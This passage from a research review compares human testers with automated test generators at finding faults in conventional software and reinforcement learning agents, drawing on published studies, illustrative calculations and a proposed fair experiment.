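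Informed consent also requires telling participants in real-world tests that the agent may fail and what could happen to them if it does. As in the studies with planted faults, this warning may make people search harder for failures than ordinary users would.

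## What each approach finds for the same effort

A fair comparison would give people and an automated test generator the same reinforcement learning agent and the same budget, then count what each found. Three searches of arXiv found no study that did this, though one may exist, since the searches did not cover the wider web or papers published only in journals. Kang and colleagues compared six ways of generating tests on equal terms, but without human testers. The user studies did not include automated generators. According to *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026), a review of work on ordinary software, researchers still lack a systematic plan for combining people with fuzzers.

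The nearest evidence comes from conventional programs, training code and a text classifier.

### Students, users and an automatic tester

In *Finding Faults*, Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues compared three ways of finding faults in software written in the programming language Eiffel. Eiffel code can include contracts, which are rules about what each part of the program requires and guarantees. A contract for a bank account might require every deposit to be positive. The automatic tester, AutoTest, runs the code with random values, including extremes such as the largest possible number, and records a failure when a run breaks a contract or stops with an error.

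Thirteen computer science students had two hours to find as many faults as they could in three pieces of code. They could use any method except AutoTest, and all of them tested by hand. AutoTest ran for 90 minutes on each piece. Both the students and AutoTest used the same contracts to judge whether a test had failed, so the comparison mainly measured how well each found situations that cause failures.

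The students and AutoTest together found 16 faults. The students found 14 between them and AutoTest found 11, with nine in common. AutoTest therefore found only 64% of the faults that the students found, although the researchers conclude that it detects almost all the faults that people detect. More than 60% of the students found three of the five faults that AutoTest missed. One of these three was an infinite loop, which AutoTest could not have reported even with a longer search, because it does not count a run that takes too long as a failure.

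The researchers also published how many students found each fault, which makes it possible to calculate what smaller teams would have found on average.

| Testers | Time spent | Faults found, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 2 person-hours | 4.3 |
| Two students | 4 person-hours | 6.8 |
| Five students | 10 person-hours | 10.0 |
| Seven students | 14 person-hours | 11.2 |
| All 13 students | 26 person-hours | 14 |
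| AutoTest | 4.5 computer-hours | 11 |

AutoTest therefore did about as well as seven students and probably cost much less. But all 13 students together found more than AutoTest did. Three small pieces of code, two with planted faults, are also a narrow basis for estimating how many people an automated tool can match in general.

The results were very different when AutoTest was compared with real users, who were professional programmers reporting faults in a widely used Eiffel library over almost three years. AutoTest could process the code containing 25 of these faults, and it found four of them in half an hour per piece of code. It also found 264 faults that no user had reported, although many of its findings came from file-handling errors that may not be genuine faults. In a wider test of the library, about 30% of the faults AutoTest found involved missing or extreme values, which never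 appeared in the users' reports. Users may not encounter such values, or may not bother to report the resulting faults.

The users also reported problems that AutoTest could not recognise, such as an operator that did the wrong thing without breaking any contract. Similarly, a collision counter does not detect a motorway agent that tailgates without crashing. However, the users' reports came from three years of use and AutoTest's results from half an hour of computing, so the effort was not equal. The software tested was also a library of conventional code, which does not choose its actions as an agent does.

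*Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019) also directly compares people with automated agents, with both looking for bugs in the same video games. In one game, a simple baseline agent beat half of the individual human testers. Different people took different paths and found different bugs, so the researchers recommend recruiting a varied group of testers. Because the study tested games rather than agents, it measures how well people explore a game but not how well they judge an agent's decisions.

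### Giving people a tool

A company might combine the two approaches by giving its testers a generator. Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015), in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, ran two experiments with 97 people, nearly all of them students. Participants had an hour to write tests for a piece of Java code with five planted faults. Some wrote the tests by hand, and others started with tests from a generator called EvoSuite and edited them.

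In the second experiment, each of the 48 participants worked once with the generator and once without it, on different code. The table gives the averages. Coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. A wrong test is one that a correct version of the program would fail.

| Code | Coverage: with generator / by hand | Planted faults found: with generator / by hand | Wrong tests: with generator / by hand |
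|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line options | 92% / 36% | 0.33 / 0.58 | 10.5 / 1.6 |
| Fractions | 98% / 92% | 1.92 / 1.17 | 5.1 / 9.5 |
| Document types | 86% / 39% | 0.83 / 1.00 | 3.2 / 2.1 |
| List of numbers | 80% / 64% | 0.75 / 0.08 | 2.5 / 1.8 |

The generator raised coverage in every case and more than doubled it in two. None of the differences in faults found was statistically significant. On average, people found fewer than one in five faults, with or without the generator.

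This is because EvoSuite has no description of what the program should do, so its tests record what the program currently does, including any mistakes. If a faulty program returns 2 for 1/2 + 1/2, the generated test will have 2 as its expected result, and a person has to notice and correct it. In the first experiment, the generated tests for the command-line code could have revealed an average of three of the five faults if participants had corrected the expected results. Participants who used the tests found an average of only 0.38. A configuration error also made EvoSuite produce misleading tests for the document-type code, and none of the participants pointed this out.

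The same could happen if a fuzzer generated hundreds of driving episodes and a user had to decide which were acceptable. The user would no longer have to find situations but would have many more to judge. This matters less when the failure is a fall or a collision, which a program can flag.

Bouchoucha tested RLExplorer, a tool that automates more of the judging. It monitors an agent's training and displays warnings with possible causes, for example when the agent explores too little. The 15 participants, who all worked with reinforcement learning, examined a training program containing five planted faults. The program was for Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task. They had 15 minutes without the tool, then 10 minutes with it.

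On average, participants diagnosed 0.87 faults without RLExplorer and a further 3.13 with it. Six people found no faults by hand, but everyone found at least one with the tool. The number of faults per minute was 5.4 times as high with the tool, though part of that increase may have come from practice, because everyone used the tool second, on the same program, after studying the code for 15 minutes. The researchers shortened the second period to compensate, but a better design would have had half of the participants start with the tool.

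The task also suited RLExplorer, which had checks for all five types of fault. The researchers had marked where each fault was, so participants only had to work out what was wrong. The result suggests that a diagnostic tool helps practitioners with faults it was built to detect. It does not show how practitioners would compare with a test generator, and laypeople could not have attempted the task.

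People with different backgrounds may also find different failures. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes how contractors and researchers searched for passages that a text classifier would misjudge. The two groups tended to find different examples, so a team of only researchers or only contractors could miss failures that the other group would find. However, a text classifier's earlier decisions do not affect its later inputs, unlike a reinforcement learning agent's.

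### How many testers and how many episodes

If each tester has a probability p of noticing a fault and the testers work independently, the chance that at least one of n testers notices it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five testers and p = 0.3, this gives 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. If none of the testers can recognise the fault, p = 0 and the result is zero however many testers there are.

An average detection chance of 30% can also hide large differences between faults. If each tester has a 60% chance of noticing each fault in one half and no chance of noticing the rest, the average is still 30%. Five testers would then find 99% of the first half and none of the second, or just under 50% overall. The effect was smaller among the Eiffel students. Each found 27% of the 16 known faults on average, so the formula gives 79% for five students. Teams of five actually found 63%, because many students found the same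 easy faults.

For random testing, the corresponding formula is

1 − (1 − r × d)ⁿ

where r is the share of episodes that contain the failure, d is the chance that the oracle recognises it and n is the number of episodes. A search of 100,000 random episodes has a 63% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes, provided that the oracle always recognises it. If the oracle recognises it half the time, the chance falls to 39%, and if never, to zero.

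Suppose five people each watch the motorway agent for 90 minutes in real time. At 40 seconds per episode, they see 675 episodes in total, which gives them a 0.7% chance of seeing the 1-in-100,000 failure. Suppose also that they notice every collision they see, and that each person has a 30% chance of recognising tailgating as a failure after watching their share of the episodes. The next table compares them with a program that runs 100,000 episodes and recognises only collisions.

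| Failure | Five people, 675 episodes | Program, 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in 1 of 100,000 episodes | 0.7% | 63% |
| Collision in 1 of 1,000 episodes | 49% | practically 100% |
| Tailgating in 1 of 20 episodes | 83% | 0% |

These percentages depend on invented numbers, but they show why it matters both how often a failure happens and how hard it is to recognise. A good generator would make the program more likely to find rare collisions by choosing dangerous situations, and could do the same for people if they watched its recordings. Adding a rule about following distance would raise the last figure in the program's column from 0% to nearly 100%.

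### The cost of written checks

The seven students who wrote rules for the Tug of War agent provide a rough estimate of what human effort costs. They worked for about 1.5 hours each after their tutorial and produced 110 sound or plausible rules:

110 / (7 × 1.5) ≈ 10 rules per person-hour

This figure is optimistic. It falls to about eight usable rules per hour when the half-hour tutorial is included. The researchers also had to judge all 126 rules, including the 16 wrong ones. If that took five minutes per rule, it would add 10.5 expert hours and reduce the rate to fewer than five per hour. The estimate also omits the effort of recruiting the students, building the interface and connecting it to the agent.

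More importantly, each rule can't be counted as a separate fault, because many of the rules were near-copies and some may describe mistakes that the agent never makes. Neither this figure nor a generator's effort per failure measures the effort needed to find a distinct fault.

On the other hand, a team that tests a new version of its agent every week can spread the students' time over many tests.

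### Mutation testing as a common yardstick

Mutation testing lets researchers compare sets of tests without knowing all of an agent's faults. They deliberately make faulty versions of the agent, called mutants, and check whether the tests can tell them from the original. Thomas and colleagues built µPRL to do this with mutants based on their catalogue of developers' mistakes.

1. They train ten copies of the agent, each with a different sequence of random starting situations.
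2. They introduce a mistake, such as too little training or too little weight on future rewards, and train ten mutants on the same sequences. Each mutant then has a matching original.
3. They run the tests on both agents in each pair and count the failures.
4. They use Fisher's exact test to check whether the difference in failures is too large to put down to chance. If the mutant fails significantly more often (p < 0.05), the tests have "killed" it.

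For example, if the original fails 2 of 50 tests and the mutant fails 10, p is about 0.03 and the tests kill the mutant. If the mutant fails only 6, p is about 0.27 and the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, averaged across the kinds of mistake. If a set of tests kills six of ten mutants that had too little training and two of ten that had the wrong weight on future rewards, its score is (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4.

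The researchers leave out mutants that are too easy or too hard to detect. A mutant is too easy if it fails in more than 90% of the training situations that the original handles. It is too hard if even the full set of training situations cannot distinguish it from the original. They also leave out pairs in which the mutant is better than the original.

To check that the score was informative, Thomas and colleagues compared a weak set of tests with a strong one. For the weak set, they took the 50 of 200 random situations in which the original agent was most securely in control. For the strong set, they trained a predictor on each mutant's earlier failures and used it to choose 100 dangerous situations. For one lunar-lander agent, the weak tests scored 0.08 and the strong tests 0.73. For one Cart Pole agent, the scores were close, at 0.66 and 0.71, because the agent was so fragile that even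 easy tests exposed its mutants.

The score can therefore separate very good tests from very poor ones on the harder tasks. It is less clear whether it can separate two reasonable sets, because the researchers chose the easiest situations they could for the weak set. The strong set also had twice as many tests, which makes a significant difference easier to detect.

Researchers could use the same score to compare laypeople with a generator, though nobody appears to have tried this. They could ask laypeople to choose 50 situations they expect to be difficult, have a generator choose another 50, and run both sets on the same mutants. The generator should not learn from a mutant's training log unless the people can also watch that mutant.

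Because a program counts the failures, such a test would measure how well people choose situations but not how well they judge behaviour. Failure counts might well miss a mutant like the *Space Invaders* agent that could not see its own ship. People identified that agent with the help of altered images, but a mutation score would not reflect this.

### A fair experiment

An experiment that also measures judgement should use a finished agent with natural faults, because planted ones can spoil the comparison. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), about a third of runs had an accident even without planted faults. Only planted faults with strong effects could be distinguished from this background rate, and random testing found all of them, so the more careful method could hardly do better. The experiment should therefore use an agent that rarely crashes.

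Separate groups of laypeople, experienced drivers and reinforcement learning experts would test the same motorway agent in the same simulator. Several automated test generators would also test it, as would random testing, which Kang and colleagues say earlier studies often left out. A further group would combine people and software, for example by following *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. In that paper, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) trained a program to imitate how people pick out critical moments in traffic, then used it to guide an automated search, which produced failures with more safety violations.

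Every group should get the same amount of money, since an hour of computing costs far less than an hour of an expert's time. Suppose each gets $2,000, at made-up hourly prices of $20 for laypeople, $80 for experts and $1 for computing. That buys 100 hours from laypeople or 25 from experts. If an engineer needs ten hours at the expert rate to set up a generator, $1,200 remains for 1,200 hours of computing, or 216,000 tests at 20 seconds each. Whatever the actual prices, setup clearly has to count. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) describes a similar rule for testing tools, which is to count the real bugs found after a given time, including setup and cleanup time.

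Each tester and each generator would submit recordings of suspected failures. A panel of drivers would judge all the recordings without knowing their source. A second policy or a skilled driver would then attempt the same situations to show that they were solvable. Without a shared panel, testers would judge their recordings by their own standards, while a collision counter would score the generators' recordings.

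Each group would pay for the panel's time from its own budget, so that false alarms cost it money. If five drivers each spend ten minutes on a report, 40 reports take 33 hours and cost $667, a third of the budget. A group that reported every slightly odd manoeuvre would have less money left for testing. A group whose generator found thousands of failures would have to choose which ones to submit.

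The main result would be the number of distinct faults rather than the number of failures. Two analysts could group the accepted reports by likely cause, again without knowing where they came from, and repeat the count with broader and narrower groups. They should exclude failures already in the training log, since Xu and colleagues found that a search can return mostly old ones. Each generator should run several times because, as Ciupa and colleagues point out, random testing finds a predictable number of faults but not predictable kinds. For the same reason, the experiment needs several teams of each type of person.

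Nobody knows how many natural faults an agent has, but the overlap between two groups gives a rough estimate:

total ≈ faults found by the first group × faults found by the second / faults found by both

For the Eiffel code, this gives 14 × 11 / 9 ≈ 17, one more than the 16 known faults. The formula assumes that the second group is no more or less likely to find a fault because the first group found it. The estimate will be too low if both groups find mainly the easy faults, and too high if they specialise in different kinds.

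### Which failures each approach finds

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence has to come from separate studies. The table below labels an entry "shown" if an experiment or documented case directly supports it, "inferred" if related results or the calculations above suggest it, and "untested" if the studies discussed here provide neither kind of evidence. The middle column combines people who know the task with people who have AI training, because few studies distinguish between them.

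| Type of failure | Laypeople | People with task knowledge or AI training | Automated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent crashes and falls | Inferred: visible within a few episodes | Inferred: visible within a few episodes | Shown: random testing and fuzzers find many |
| Crashes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes | Inferred: people watch too few episodes to see them | Inferred: good guesses about hard situations may help | Shown: search guided by past failures can find them quickly |
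| High reward for pursuing the wrong goal | Inferred: visible to anyone who knows the goal | Shown: researchers noticed the circling boat | Inferred: missed unless a rule states the goal |
| Unsafe driving without a crash | Inferred from viewers' safety ratings | Inferred from the same ratings | Inferred: found only with a suitable rule |
| Impossible predictions | Untested | Shown: gamers found about a quarter of the known cases with a review procedure | Shown: scripts find them once people supply the rules |
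| Blindness to part of the scene | Shown: most people identified the faulty agent with altered images | Untested | Untested: software could move objects and compare the agent's actions |
| Exploitable weakness in a very strong player | Untested | Shown: a Go expert exploited one after a program had revealed it | Shown: a trained adversary found it |
| Poor cooperation with a human partner | Inferred: players disliked a Hanabi agent but did not list its faults | Shown: researchers' hand-written kitchen tests exposed failures | Inferred: simulated partners reveal part of the problem |
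| Mistakes in the training program | Untested | Shown: practitioners found some | Shown: diagnostic programs found some |
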